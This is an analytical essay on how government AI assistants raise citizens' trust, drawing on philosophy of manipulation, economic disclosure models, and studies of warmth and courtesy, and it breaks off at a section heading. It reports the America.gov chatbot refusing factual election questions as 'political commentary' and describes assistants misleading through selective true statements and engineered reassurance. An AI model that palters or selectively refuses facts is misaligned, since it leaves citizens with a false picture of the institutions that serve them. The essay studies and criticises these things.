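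The main objection is that some techniques still work after disclosure. Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* gives the example of Zaire, an expert in online advertising who has no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how and why the advertisers targeted her and tries to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision anyway. Similarly, a claimant may know that the agency picked a gentle voice to soothe her, yet still feel soothed and remain confident, even though the disclosure has not made her confidence any better grounded.

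Klenk also objects to defining manipulation as hidden influence. On that definition, an influence stops being manipulation once the target sees through it, so whether someone was manipulated depends on how alert they were. Governments may then prefer to educate the public instead of restraining the manipulators. For example, an agency criticized for its soothing chatbot could publish advice on resisting such chatbots instead of changing its own.

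Some legitimate plans also fail the test. The encyclopedia's example is a police raid on the mafia, which would be useless if the police announced the date. The usual remedy is to state the principle more generally. The police can openly say that they carry out surprise raids, and a benefits agency can say that it checks for fraud while keeping the details confidential. But an agency could also safely publish a statement like "We instruct our assistant to communicate helpfully" and use it to cover almost any instruction. The disclosure therefore has to be specific enough to include whatever produces the effect.

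Kant's own version of the test has a weakness that matters for public bodies. He thought that a ruler with irresistible power could openly threaten rebels with death, since publicity would not frustrate the plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the stronger a despot is, the more principles pass the test. A benefits agency is not a despot, but its claimants cannot go elsewhere, so it could admit to quite a lot and still have them as users. The useful version of the test is whether citizens' confidence would survive disclosure, not whether the agency would still get its way.

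### The reasoning test

A third approach is to ask how the message affects the citizen's judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have described manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. The pressure account explains why nagging and emotional blackmail seem manipulative, but it is hard to make someone confident by nagging them, so the other two accounts matter more here.

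Taken literally, "bypassing reason" covers very little. The standard example is subliminal advertising, whose power people have greatly exaggerated. A claimant who reads an assistant's answer and thinks about it has not had her reason bypassed in that sense. If the phrase means any non-rational influence, it covers too much, including graphic pictures of what smoking does to people and a smart suit at a job interview. The suit is poor evidence of what someone is like to work with, but few people would call it manipulative.

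Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, offers a more useful standard. Noggle argues that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and that to manipulate someone is to try to make theirs fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice.

The main advantage of this standard is that it leaves room for emotion. Suppose a claimant has until Friday to appeal. Worry suits her situation, so an assistant that makes her a little worried is helping her. An assistant that calms her so much that she misses the deadline has damaged her judgement, however kind it sounded. The standard can also apply to people who mean well. Noggle remarks that ordinarily moral people, who would never steal from or assault anyone, often manipulate their friends and loved ones. Officials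 who sincerely want to help claimants could manipulate them too.

Philosophers disagree about which standard to apply. Noggle's 1996 paper uses the influencer's own view of which beliefs are true and which feelings are fitting, while others use the facts. Suppose the head of the appeals office believes, wrongly, that her staff read every file, and has the assistant tell claimants so. She is informing them by her own standard but giving them a false belief by the factual one. Her own standard seems right for deciding whether to blame her. But the facts matter more to the claimants, and the factual standard is easier to apply to a language model, whose view of the appeals office (if it has one) is hard to establish.

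Charm is a difficult case for this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that charm offensives seem manipulative even though they do not clearly involve a trick or a faulty state of mind. Suppose an assistant has been patient and funny through ten conversations about parking permits. The citizen likes it, which is a fitting response, so she is readier to believe it when it tells her in the eleventh that appeals are fair. It is hard to say where her reasoning went wrong, since people sensibly give more credit to those who have treated them well. But the evidence test catches the problem, because the assistant would have been just as charming if the appeals office were dreadful, which gives its charm a likelihood ratio close to 1.

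### The care test

Klenk says the fault lies in how the manipulator chooses a method. On his definition, someone manipulates a person if he aims to get her to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for it. That is, he would have chosen the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. He need not be conscious of this, and he may care very much that the reasons exist. For example, parents often know that a young child has good reason to wear a coat, but they use whatever method gets the child to put it on.

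Klenk's example of a digital influence is Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users reminders. A reminder is manipulative if the designers chose it to increase use of the app no matter what, but the same reminder is not manipulative if they chose it to show people that they have reason to meditate.

This account fits a system that someone has optimised for a trust score, such as software that tests several drafts of an answer on citizens and keeps the one that scores highest. Because it selects only on the score, the software may keep a soothing draft. If it keeps one that includes the tribunal's figures, a warmer draft that scores higher could still replace it the next month.

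Nobody need have lied or meant to mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar algorithm, which tests versions of a web page and keeps those that increase some target behaviour. It could easily settle on influences that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers deny that this is manipulation because no one intends it, and others call it "manipulation-like" or blame designers for taking too little care. The care test avoids much of this dispute, because an inspector can find out what the selection procedure responds to without deciding whether software has intentions. It also suggests discarding, before anyone looks at the scores, every draft that gives the citizen no reason she could check.

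Klenk explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that his earlier word, "carelessness", misled readers because it suggested lazy people rather than clever schemers. He now uses "indifference" instead. An agency that runs forty meticulous trials of its wording is careful in the ordinary sense, but it may still be indifferent to whether the winning version informs anyone.

One objection is that the test is too broad, since most selling and much parenting would count as manipulation. Klenk accepts this because he does not think manipulation is always wrong. His position is consistent, but an official would still need another way to tell which cases matter.

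The harder counterexample to the care test is an agency that publishes its favourable audit only because focus groups liked it, and would have published something irrelevant if that had scored better. The agency fails the test, but its message still has a likelihood ratio of 8, and citizens who are persuaded by the audit's findings have warranted trust. The test can also err in the other direction. A conscientious official might pass it by writing a detailed explanation of why appeals are fair, yet mislead her readers because she doesn't know that the staff have stopped reading the medical evidence.

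### Five hard cases

A man calls the agency's voice assistant because his payment has stopped and he cannot buy food. The assistant gently tells him it is sorry and explains how to get an emergency payment. The gentle voice would still help if the agency told everyone that it uses one so that distressed people can take in the next step. If the voice calms his panic, it probably improves his judgement. But any agency can buy a gentle voice, so it is no evidence of how the agency decides appeals. Gulati and Oliver describe a halo effect, in which users infer from one pleasant trait, such as politeness, that a chatbot is also competent. If the caller also concludes that the agency will handle his appeal well, that extra confidence is engineered, even if nobody wanted it.

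An assistant must have some tone, but that does not excuse whatever tone the agency chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He cannot avoid bumping into people, but this does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, the agency may choose a kind tone because it helps callers, but not because it makes them less likely to question a decision. Of the four tests, the care test is the best for telling these reasons apart.

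An **official logo** on the government's own website is good evidence that the citizen has reached the real agency, because an impostor would find it hard to put one there. In an email it is much weaker evidence, since anyone can copy a picture. In either place, it is almost no evidence that the assistant's answers are correct or that appeals are fair. The logo easily passes the disclosure test, since everyone knows what logos are for, but passing can prove little. New York's MyCity chatbot openly carried the city's name and still gave wrong answers. A logo that identifies who is answerable for the service gives citizens a real reason to use it, but an agency that makes the logo larger because trust scores go up is no longer using it to show who is answerable.

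An agency has lost a claimant's file, and its AI assistant apologises. If the assistant apologises whenever a user sounds angry, the apology is about as likely to come from a bad agency as from a good one, so it is little evidence that the agency can be trusted. It would also lose its effect if the claimant knew what triggered it, and it may mislead her into thinking that someone at the agency knows about her file. An apology that admits the specific mistake and comes with a remedy is better evidence, because bad agencies are less likely to offer one.

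Even then, she has also learned that the agency loses files. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that good agencies lose 2% of files and bad ones lose 10%, a ratio of 0.2. Suppose also that after losing a file, 60% of good agencies and 15% of bad ones admit it unprompted and fix it, a ratio of 4. The two ratios multiply to 0.8, so a claimant who was 50% confident that the agency was good should end up about 44% confident. A good apology should restore most of the trust lost through the mistake. If she ends up trusting the agency more than she did before it lost her file, then on these numbers the apology has raised her trust more than the evidence supports.

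An agency's assistant might tell a worried claimant the true story of Maria, whose payment the agency restored in nine days. Nearly every agency could tell a story like this, since one that decides 10,000 appeals a year and handles 99% of them badly still has 100 successes. The story would lose most of its force if the assistant added that the agency had picked its fastest case of the year. It also draws the claimant's attention to one case when the overall record matters more. If the agency chose the story to raise confidence, without regard to whether it was typical, it fails the care test as well. The story would be acceptable if the agency had picked it to show how to fill in the form and the assistant said so.

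Suppose the agency decides appeals well, but few claimants read audits, so most claimants' confidence stays at 50%. The agency adds a moving progress bar that says "A specialist is reading your file now", although no specialist will open the file until next week. Confidence rises to 89%, the level the audit would have justified. But a bad agency could display the same progress bar, so the whole 39-point rise is engineered.

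The trick would stop working if the agency disclosed it, and it gives claimants a true belief about the agency by giving them a false one about their files. Philosophers who define manipulation by its effect on reasoning differ on such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that for Massimo Renzo, manipulation can lead people to do what they have reason to do but for the wrong reason. Anne Barnhill's definition refers to lapses that are typically or probably not in the person's interest, so a trick that encourages claimants to file good appeals might not meet it. The agency does count as manipulative under Klenk's test, because it cares that claimants have reasons to trust it but not whether the progress bar reveals those reasons.

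The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick might have been more lenient, since he held that an act can be right if done secretly even if it would be wrong done openly. Whether or not a good end excuses the trick, it has a practical drawback. If the appeals office gets worse, the progress bar will keep claimants just as confident, so they will have no warning.

### Choosing a test

The table gives each test's verdict on trust in how the agency decides appeals.

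| Case | Evidence | Disclosure | Reasoning | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind tone | No support | Passes if the aim is to help the caller | Passes unless comfort becomes belief in the agency | Depends on why the agency chose it |
| Official logo | No support, though it can show who is speaking | Passes | Doubtful if people assume someone has checked the answers | Passes if it is there to identify the agency |
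| Apology | Some support if it is specific and comes with a repair | Fails if anger triggers it automatically | Fails if nobody at the agency knows of the fault | Fails if anger triggers it automatically |
| Chosen success story | Almost no support | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Trick by a good agency | No support | Fails | Fails on most accounts | Fails |

The tests give the same result for the success story and nearly the same for the trick, so an agency has little excuse for using either. They differ most on the kind tone and the logo, which have legitimate uses and raise trust as a side effect. It is sensible for an agency to keep both, but not to treat the trust they produce as a sign that it has earned any.

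The evidence test is best for deciding how much confidence a message should produce, so researchers need it to measure whether citizens trust too much. The disclosure test suits an official drafting a system prompt, because she can apply it without data and before anyone has used the assistant. When a particular citizen has come to harm, the reasoning test helps to establish how the assistant affected her judgement. The care test is most useful to an auditor examining how an agency or a developer selects answers, particularly when software selects them and there is no author to question.

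The two tests also require different kinds of access. The woman whose disability payment stopped can apply the evidence test herself, but people outside the agency can apply the care test only if it lets them see its instructions and testing records.

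## Can an AI mislead people about an institution with true statements?

An assistant can mislead a claimant without telling her anything false. Suppose the woman whose disability payment stopped asks how often the agency gets appeals right. The assistant truthfully replies that trained staff review every appeal and that the agency decided 94% of them on time last year. It doesn't mention that tribunals overturned more than half of the decisions that claimants took further. She concludes that the agency is careful, but she has learned nothing about how often its decisions are right.

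### Paltering

Psychologists call it paltering when someone uses true statements to create a false impression. Paltering differs from lying, which requires a false statement, and from simple omission, which requires no statement.

Todd Rogers and four colleagues studied paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, in *Artful Paltering* (2017). They ran two pilot studies and six experiments, mostly about negotiation. In one of their examples, a company's sales have grown for ten years but are expected to be flat next year. A negotiator could hide this by saying that sales have grown consistently for a decade. More than half of the executives the researchers surveyed on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School admitted to paltering in some or most of their negotiations, and many preferred it to outright lying.

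In the experiments, people took part in negotiations, or read about them, in which one side told the truth, paltered or lied. Palterers tended to get better deals than people who told the truth. But their negotiations were also more likely to end without a deal, and their reputations suffered when the other side found out. Palterers felt fairly honest because they thought about whether their statements were accurate, while their listeners thought about the false impression and felt deceived. Listeners judged paltering especially harshly when it came in reply to a direct question.

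That last finding matters for assistants because nearly everything they write answers a direct question. An agency's staff may also share the palterer's blind spot. If they review the answer about trained staff and punctual decisions one sentence at a time, they will find nothing to correct, and software that checks each claim separately will miss the problem too. To catch it, the staff would have to compare what the claimant now believes with what the agency knows.

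Negotiators expect some gamesmanship from each other, but a citizen asking a public body about her own appeal probably expects less. She may be easier to mislead than the people in these experiments, and angrier afterwards, though the experiments did not test this. The model could also mislead her without anyone at the agency intending it, because the web pages it draws on may mention punctuality and leave out the tribunals.

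### Why silence should count as bad news

Economists have an argument, usually called unravelling, that this kind of selection should not work for long. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. It assumes that an organisation can hide what it knows but cannot lie about it, and that its audience is sceptical.

Imagine four appeals offices that decide 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of their cases correctly. Citizens know these four figures but not which office has which. If every office keeps quiet, citizens expect each to be right 60% of the time, the average. This understates the best office's record, so it publishes its 90%. Citizens now know that the silent offices average 50%. The 70% office therefore publishes too, which brings the average of the remaining two down to 40%, and the 50% office follows. Only the worst office stays silent, and citizens can work out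 that its figure is 30%.

No law forced the offices to publish. The pressure came from citizens who wondered why an office with good results would hide them. This argument holds only if publishing is cheap, citizens can trust the published figure, and they know that the office has a figure to publish. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling is incomplete if outsiders cannot tell whether an organisation is hiding information or never had it. Many public bodies are in that position. An agency that has never counted its wrong refusals has nothing to disclose, and a claimant cannot distinguish it from an agency that counted them and hid a bad result.

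People also have to be sceptical enough of silence, and experiments suggest that many are not. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but not lie. The other player guessed the number and earned more for accurate guesses, while the first earned more when the guess was high. Fully sceptical guessers would have answered silence with a guess of 1, so everyone with a higher number would have revealed it.

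In fact, players revealed high numbers and often hid low ones. Guessers tended to guess too high when a number was hidden, so hiding low numbers benefited players. On average, the players who hid their numbers had correctly predicted how guessers would respond. Guessers grew more sceptical when they learned the true number after each round. A claimant rarely gets that feedback, since she may never see the figures the agency withheld.

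*Complex Disclosure* (2022), by the same three economists, reports a related weakness. This time players had to report their number truthfully but could make the report complicated, for example by giving a long string of numbers to add up. They chose complicated reports more than half the time, and guessers made systematic mistakes that benefited the reporting players. So an agency that must publish its record can still make it hard to understand, and an assistant could help by doing the adding up for people.

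People may think harder when their income is at stake, as in a benefits appeal, than they do in a laboratory game for small sums. But there is some evidence from real purchases. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, looked at films that studios had withheld from critics before release. These films were usually below average, and audiences could have guessed this from the missing reviews. Yet the withheld films earned 10% to 30% more than similar films.

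### How far true messages can raise trust

Even a fully sceptical public can be steered to some extent. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) works out how far. In their model, the sender chooses a rule for what to say in each situation, and the audience knows the rule and updates its beliefs correctly.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 public services are reliable, and citizens know this. They will rely on a service only if they think there is at least a 50% chance that it is reliable. If an assistant says the same thing about every service, citizens still think each one has a 30% chance of being reliable, so they rely on none. If the assistant recommends exactly the reliable ones, they rely on those 30.

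The government wants people to rely on more services, so the assistant recommends all 30 reliable ones and 30 of the 70 unreliable ones. A recommended service now has a 50% chance of being reliable, which is just enough for a citizen to rely on it, so reliance doubles to 60%.

| What the assistant recommends | Belief after a recommendation | Belief without one | Services people rely on | Average belief |
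|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every service | 30% | – | 0% | 30% |
| Only the reliable ones | 100% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| The reliable ones and three in seven of the others | 50% | 0% | 60% | 30% |

This is the most the government can get. If the assistant recommended even one more unreliable service, the chance that a recommended service is reliable would fall below 50%, and citizens would stop following its recommendations. The numbers come from Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, in which a prosecutor gets a judge to convict 60% of defendants even though both know that 70% are innocent.

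The assistant can do all this with true statements. The government might design an inspection that every reliable service passes and that three in seven unreliable ones also pass, and have the assistant report the results accurately. "This service passed its inspection" would then be true, and it would be some evidence of reliability, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. But a pass leaves citizens thinking the service is exactly 50% likely to be reliable, and at that point they are indifferent between relying on it and avoiding it. On average, they do no better than if the assistant had told them nothing, and the government gets the whole benefit.

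The last column of the table is the most useful part for judging trust campaigns. Average belief stays at 30% under every rule, because good news about some services has to be balanced by bad news about the rest:

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%

This holds for any messages, as long as people know how the sender chooses them and update correctly. Messages therefore cannot raise the average trust of a rational public whose starting beliefs are accurate. If average trust rises and stays up although services have not improved, the messages either corrected people who had been too pessimistic or misled them.

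The result is about the average across all services. An agency with a good record can honestly raise trust in itself by publishing it, but then trust in agencies that cannot do the same should fall. A government should be suspicious if it installs assistants in twenty departments and trust goes up in all twenty. The increase might still be good news, since real people do not start with accurate beliefs and may well underrate their public services. To find out, somebody has to check whether people's beliefs moved towards the facts, such as the true share of appeals that tribunals overturn.

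Real citizens, unlike those in the model, also usually cannot see the rule. A citizen who takes each recommendation at face value will believe that all 60 recommended services are reliable, so her average belief is 60%, twice what it should be.

Declining to answer can mislead in the same way, because it also conveys information. Suppose half of all appeals offices are good. An assistant gives an office's record when the record is good, and otherwise offers only to help file an appeal. A citizen who knew this rule would take the second reply as proof of a bad office, and her average trust across offices would stay at 50%. If she reads nothing into the reply, she becomes certain that the good offices are good and remains 50% confident in the bad ones. Her average trust rises to 75%, even though the assistant has said nothing false.

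If the assistant refused all questions about offices' records, good or bad, people would learn nothing about an office from a refusal and wouldn't trust the office more because of it. So whether a refusal misleads people depends on which questions the assistant answers and which it refuses, and a citizen who asks only one question can't see that.

### America.gov

President Trump launched America.gov in Washington on 29 September 2026. The White House's National Design Studio built the site, and the General Services Administration, which manages buildings and technology for other agencies, runs it. According to Stan (2026), in *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*, the site uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok to answer questions with information from about 29,000 government websites, and links to the official pages behind each answer. People should be able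 to apply for services such as Medicare and passports through the site in 2027. An order Trump signed at the launch gives the budget office 90 days to tell agencies how to connect their larger online services to it.

Reporters first asked the chatbot about the president's own claims. *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, lists some of its answers. The chatbot said official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome of the 2020 election. It attributed recent warming largely to human emissions. It still used the name "Department of Defense", although Trump has renamed it the Department of War. When a reporter asked about a third term, it cited the constitutional two-term limit and pointed out that Trump had already won twice.

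While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the chatbot began telling reporters who asked again about the 2020 election that it could not answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. It also refused questions about economic statistics. In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, published in a newsletter highly critical of Trump, Legum (2026) asked about the president's claim that grocery prices had come down a long way. The chatbot had used official price data to contradict the claim that morning, but it refused the question in the afternoon and was answering such questions again by evening.

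The chatbot's answers were no more consistent the next day. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that at about 9.15 in the morning the chatbot told a reporter, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results". It gave her similar replies about the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 and about Barack Obama's birthplace. An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, but the chatbot told a colleague in Arkansas that Joe Biden had won. In Florida, the reply depended on how another colleague worded the question. The reporter was getting answers again by the time the article appeared that afternoon.

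The chatbot kept correcting the president on other subjects. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times, found that on 30 September the chatbot would not discuss fraud in the 2020 election but still said that official data did not support Trump's claim of the "worst inflation" ever under Biden.

The White House did not explain the refusals. On launch day, after a CNN fact-checker asked about the answers that contradicted Trump, it replied that the chatbot would be "updated", according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). Its fuller statement promised updates to provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources", which was consistent with a plan either to remove the answers or to protect them. The General Services Administration did not immediately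 answer Lotz's questions about the guardrails, and the chatbot declined to share its instructions.

### Neutrality or removal?

The refusals can be defended. People come to a service site to renew a passport, and a government may reasonably decide to keep its chatbot out of political arguments. An administration that lets its own assistant rule on political disputes has a conflict of interest, and citizens of the other party might stop using the assistant altogether. A refusal is also better than a slanted answer because it is visible, and someone told that the chatbot won't discuss elections can look up the result elsewhere.

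The inconsistency may also have had innocent causes. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, told Lotz that factual questions with political overtones may be close to what a model treats as too political, so whether it answers is a matter of chance. Gemini and Grok may treat the same question differently. The site also stores some answers for up to two hours and may give users an old one.

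The other reading is that somebody removed facts the president disliked. The refusals began during his launch event, after the chatbot had embarrassed him. They covered matters on which official sources are clear, such as who won an election and whether Congress impeached a president. One of the refused questions in Lotz's article was what official government documents said about 6 January. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, said that chance might explain the pattern, but that the guardrails could also be shaping answers to suit the president or his party.

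Neither reading fits all of the evidence. A strict neutrality rule should have blocked the question about Biden's inflation record, which is as political as anything the chatbot refused. An effort to protect the president should have blocked it too, and should not have allowed the other answers back within hours. The refusals repeat the phrase "political commentary" so closely that there is probably a standing instruction against such commentary, which the two models may have applied unevenly. That would explain much of what reporters saw, but it would still be unclear whether the instruction existed before the launch or whether someone wrote or tightened it while Trump was on stage.

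The best evidence would be the dated versions of the system prompt and of the filters around the models, with the reason for each change. An instruction banning all election topics would be evidence of neutrality if it dated from August, but not if it was added at noon on launch day after a call from the White House.

People outside the government can learn a lot by asking the chatbot matched pairs of questions, one with an answer the president would dislike and one with an answer he would welcome, such as who won in 2020 and who won in 2024. A neutral rule against giving election results should block both about equally often. Researchers would have to repeat each pair many times in fresh sessions, more than two hours apart, to allow for chance and stored answers. If the chatbot refused the 2020 question in 40 runs out of 100 and the 2024 question in 38, a neutral rule would be a plausible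 explanation. If it refused the 2024 question only twice, citizens would be getting filtered information, whether or not anyone intended that.

Even a lopsided result would not prove that officials had caused it, because models can refuse unevenly without instructions from any government. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports a Meta Oversight Board study in which Anthropic's Claude agreed to make a pamphlet critical of Trump or King Charles III but declined to make one critical of China's leader, Thailand's king or the Saudi crown prince. Paired questions can show that refusals favour one side, but finding the cause requires the operator's records.

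The wording of the refusal is a problem on either reading. It may be true that the chatbot doesn't provide political commentary, but saying so to someone who asks who won an election implies that the result is a matter of opinion. That comes very close to paltering. A neutral service tool could say that it doesn't cover elections and link to the official results at the National Archives.

What counts as "political" will matter more once people depend on the site for services. A claimant might ask whether staff cuts have lengthened the wait for disability appeals. The answer affects how long her savings have to last, but the parties also argue about it. If the assistant declines to answer because the question is political, yet still tells people about new offices and faster forms, it will give them a flattering picture of the institution using only true statements.

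### What official records leave out

America.gov could contradict the president on grocery prices only because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes them. An assistant that answers faithfully from official records cannot disclose more than those records contain, except by pointing out what is missing.

One well-documented example is Canada's first register of the AI systems that federal bodies use or are developing, which the government published in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) compares what all 409 entries describe with what they leave out. The register is detailed, with fields for each system's purpose, main users, stage of development, capabilities, data sources, developer and results, and for any collections of personal information involved. About 86% of the systems are for government employees. Companies outside the government built 38%,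 and Microsoft alone accounts for 46 systems.

But the entries explain far more about what the systems are meant to achieve than about how they can fail. Many list less work, smaller backlogs or better accuracy as expected benefits. Some call the system a pilot or an experiment, but others mention no risks, limitations or possible errors, even for tasks such as classifying and summarising documents, where some errors are likely. Almost a quarter do not specify the system's data. The entries rarely describe how staff learn to interpret a system's output or notice its failures.

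The border agency's Fuzzy Search flags travellers and goods as high-risk. It draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Yet its entry has almost nothing on how officers review the flags, so a traveller cannot tell from it whether an officer may ignore a flag or whether a flag automatically leads to a search.

Some systems may be missing from the register altogether. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, a widely criticised tool that Canada's immigration department uses in processing visa, study permit and work permit applications. They do not claim that anyone hid it, since it may be listed under another name. Only 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies appear in the register, and a reader cannot tell whether the others use no AI or have not reported it, which is the uncertainty that stops unravelling in Dye's model.

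Das and colleagues argue that such a register can create the appearance of accountability and superficially stabilize public trust. That is plausible, but they studied only the register's text and did not ask citizens whether reading it made them trust the government more. They also interpreted the entries through a framework, chosen in advance, that focuses on human judgement and office routine, which made them likely to notice that both were missing. The register is also an inventory, not an audit. The government presented it partly as a way for departments to avoid duplicating each other's work, and an entry may be short because the form asked for little.

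Unravelling does, however, suggest a way to change the form. As long as departments write free descriptions, those with good error rates can mention them and the rest can talk about efficiency. A required field for the error rate, with "not measured" as a permitted answer, would make each omission visible and show whether the department had measured the rate. Das and colleagues list no such field.

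An assistant that relied on the register would pass on the register's gaps. Suppose a student whose study permit was refused asks a government assistant whether Chinook played a part. The assistant searches the register and replies that the register lists no system of that name. The reply is accurate and cites an official source, but the student may well conclude that no software was involved.

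## How does an AI raise confidence in an institution, and by how much?

An assistant can raise a citizen's confidence in an agency by the way it speaks or by the reasons it gives. Courtesy, warmth and promises of human supervision are trust cues, and experiments on them have had mixed results. Arguments packed with facts have persuaded people more consistently. A large effect in either case does not show that the trust is warranted.

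### Kinder words about the same case

In *Enhancing Citizen-Government Communication with AI*, Zhang and Nie (2025) kept citizens' cases the same and changed the wording of the replies. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite civil servants' replies to 20 real messages from citizens to be politer, clearer and more empathetic. Each of 231 citizens read one message and then rated three original and three rewritten replies on scales from 1 to 5.

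Rewriting raised trust by 0.27 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.38), or about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings of politeness and satisfaction rose by 0.34 each, but ease of understanding rose by only 0.10, so most of the extra trust probably came from courtesy and sympathy, and little from clearer information.

The office had done the same for the person in both versions. An agency that ignored its mail for months could have its replies rewritten the same way, so the extra trust is engineered even if nobody meant to mislead. One instruction also went beyond tone and required the model to add reassurance where appropriate, for example by outlining the steps the office was taking. But a model given only the original reply has no information about any steps the reply leaves out.

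The raters were reading other people's correspondence and rated it immediately. Someone still waiting for a payment a month after a well-written reply might think less of that reply. Polishing citizens' messages can also hide things from the agency. When the model softened citizens' complaints, civil servants rated them as more polite but as calling for less empathy (3.24 instead of 3.50).

### Human-like and warm assistants

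Designers often try to make chatbots resemble people. *Trusting Humans or Bots?* (2025), a study of online government services in China, lists human-like design among the methods researchers have suggested for raising public trust in government chatbots. The theory is that people judge a chatbot by competence and warmth, as they judge a stranger, and that machines usually seem cold. Earlier research found that citizens accept government chatbots more readily when the chatbots use warm, sociable language, though people can accept a chatbot without trusting the government.

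Warmth can also backfire. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in Britain about Harborview, an invented city that floods. In the scenario, experts had recommended a risk budget for a new flood barrier, which would leave less money for other services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

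The assistant made the same arguments to everyone. With some people it also used a warm tone, with greetings, emojis and praise such as "Great question", and with some it tailored the arguments by explaining them in terms of the person's job or hobbies. The plain assistant, which did neither, was the most persuasive. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each made the assistant about 7 points less effective at lowering confidence in the experts, but an assistant with both did roughly as well as the plain one. Neither feature detectably changed how much people trusted the assistant.

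Yazan and colleagues suggest that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, and that praise may have revealed that it was trying to persuade. Participants already found the neutral version fairly warm, which left little room for improvement. Official letters may leave more, which could explain why a kinder tone helped in Zhang and Nie's experiment.

The assistant influenced people whatever its tone. Of the people who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after the conversation, while only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it then approved it. Every group talked to an assistant, so some of the change may have come from simply thinking about the budget again. The experiment also measured trust in the assistant and confidence in invented experts, not trust in a real public body. It added warmth through instructions alone, whereas training a model to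 be warm can also make it less accurate.

### Assurances, citations and good news about AI

An agency can also promise that a human remains in charge. Naomi Aoki, a public administration researcher at the University of Tokyo, tested this promise in an online experiment in Japan about using AI to help draft nursing care plans. Participants trusted the AI more when they read that humans were "still in the decision loop".

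Bjorn Kleizen and colleagues got a nearly opposite result in *Do citizens trust trustworthy artificial intelligence?* (2023). In two survey experiments, they gave members of the public information about safeguards on government AI projects, including legal compliance, limits on data collection, protection against discrimination and human oversight. The information had little or no effect on people's trust or on their support for the projects. People's existing attitudes to government, AI and privacy were better predictors of both.

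The difference may come from how specific the promise was. People can picture what a nurse might notice in a care plan more easily than what an ethics policy does. Neither experiment tested whether the safeguards worked, though. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* raises the concern that oversight might induce unwarranted trust instead of reducing the risks. A human who reads each file and can overrule the machine is a good reason for trust, but an agency could use the same words to describe one who approves two hundred cases an hour.

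*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations. Readers can open citations to check an answer, but they may become more confident merely because they could check it, without doing so. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a large experiment that kept the AI's output the same and changed only its presentation on the page. Some designs raised trust even when that trust was unwarranted.

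Reading about a government's use of AI can change how much people trust that government. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), people who read that AI was handling routine tasks and bringing tangible benefits trusted government more than people who read about purely human management, though their trust remained moderate. Other descriptions of AI lowered trust. When the description stressed dependence on AI, 81.6% of people felt a lack of control, compared with 45.4% of those who read about human management.

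### Scripted courtesy at the roadside

Public bodies were testing scripts for building trust well before they had chatbots. The scripts draw on the theory of procedural justice, which holds that people judge an authority largely by whether it listens to them, explains itself, applies its rules evenly and treats them with respect.

In the Queensland Community Engagement Trial, which Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues ran in 2009 and 2010, police stopped drivers for random breath tests at 60 roadside operations. At half of them, officers followed a script in which they explained that the stops were random, talked about road deaths, asked for the driver's views and thanked the driver. Drivers who heard the script rated the officers as fairer and more respectful, and reported more trust in the police. Only about 13% of drivers returned the questionnaire, so the rest may have felt differently.

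Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tried a similar approach in Scotland in the winter of 2013–14, with traffic police units in matched pairs. Drivers' trust in the officers and satisfaction with their conduct ended up lower than among drivers who dealt with units that carried on as usual. The researchers later talked to the officers and found that many resented the exercise. Scotland had just merged its regional police forces, and officers felt that managers had imposed the new messages on them without proper explanation.

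If that resentment was the cause, drivers were detecting a real problem in the police force, because the force could not make its unhappy officers sound sincere. An AI assistant will sound just as courteous when it speaks for an agency in turmoil as for a well-run one, so citizens lose a clue they used to get from the person in front of them.

Courtesy during traffic stops is also part of good policing. A driver who expects officers to be civil because they have been civil to her has warranted trust in their manners, though not in how they investigate burglaries.

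### How trust passes between an institution and its assistant

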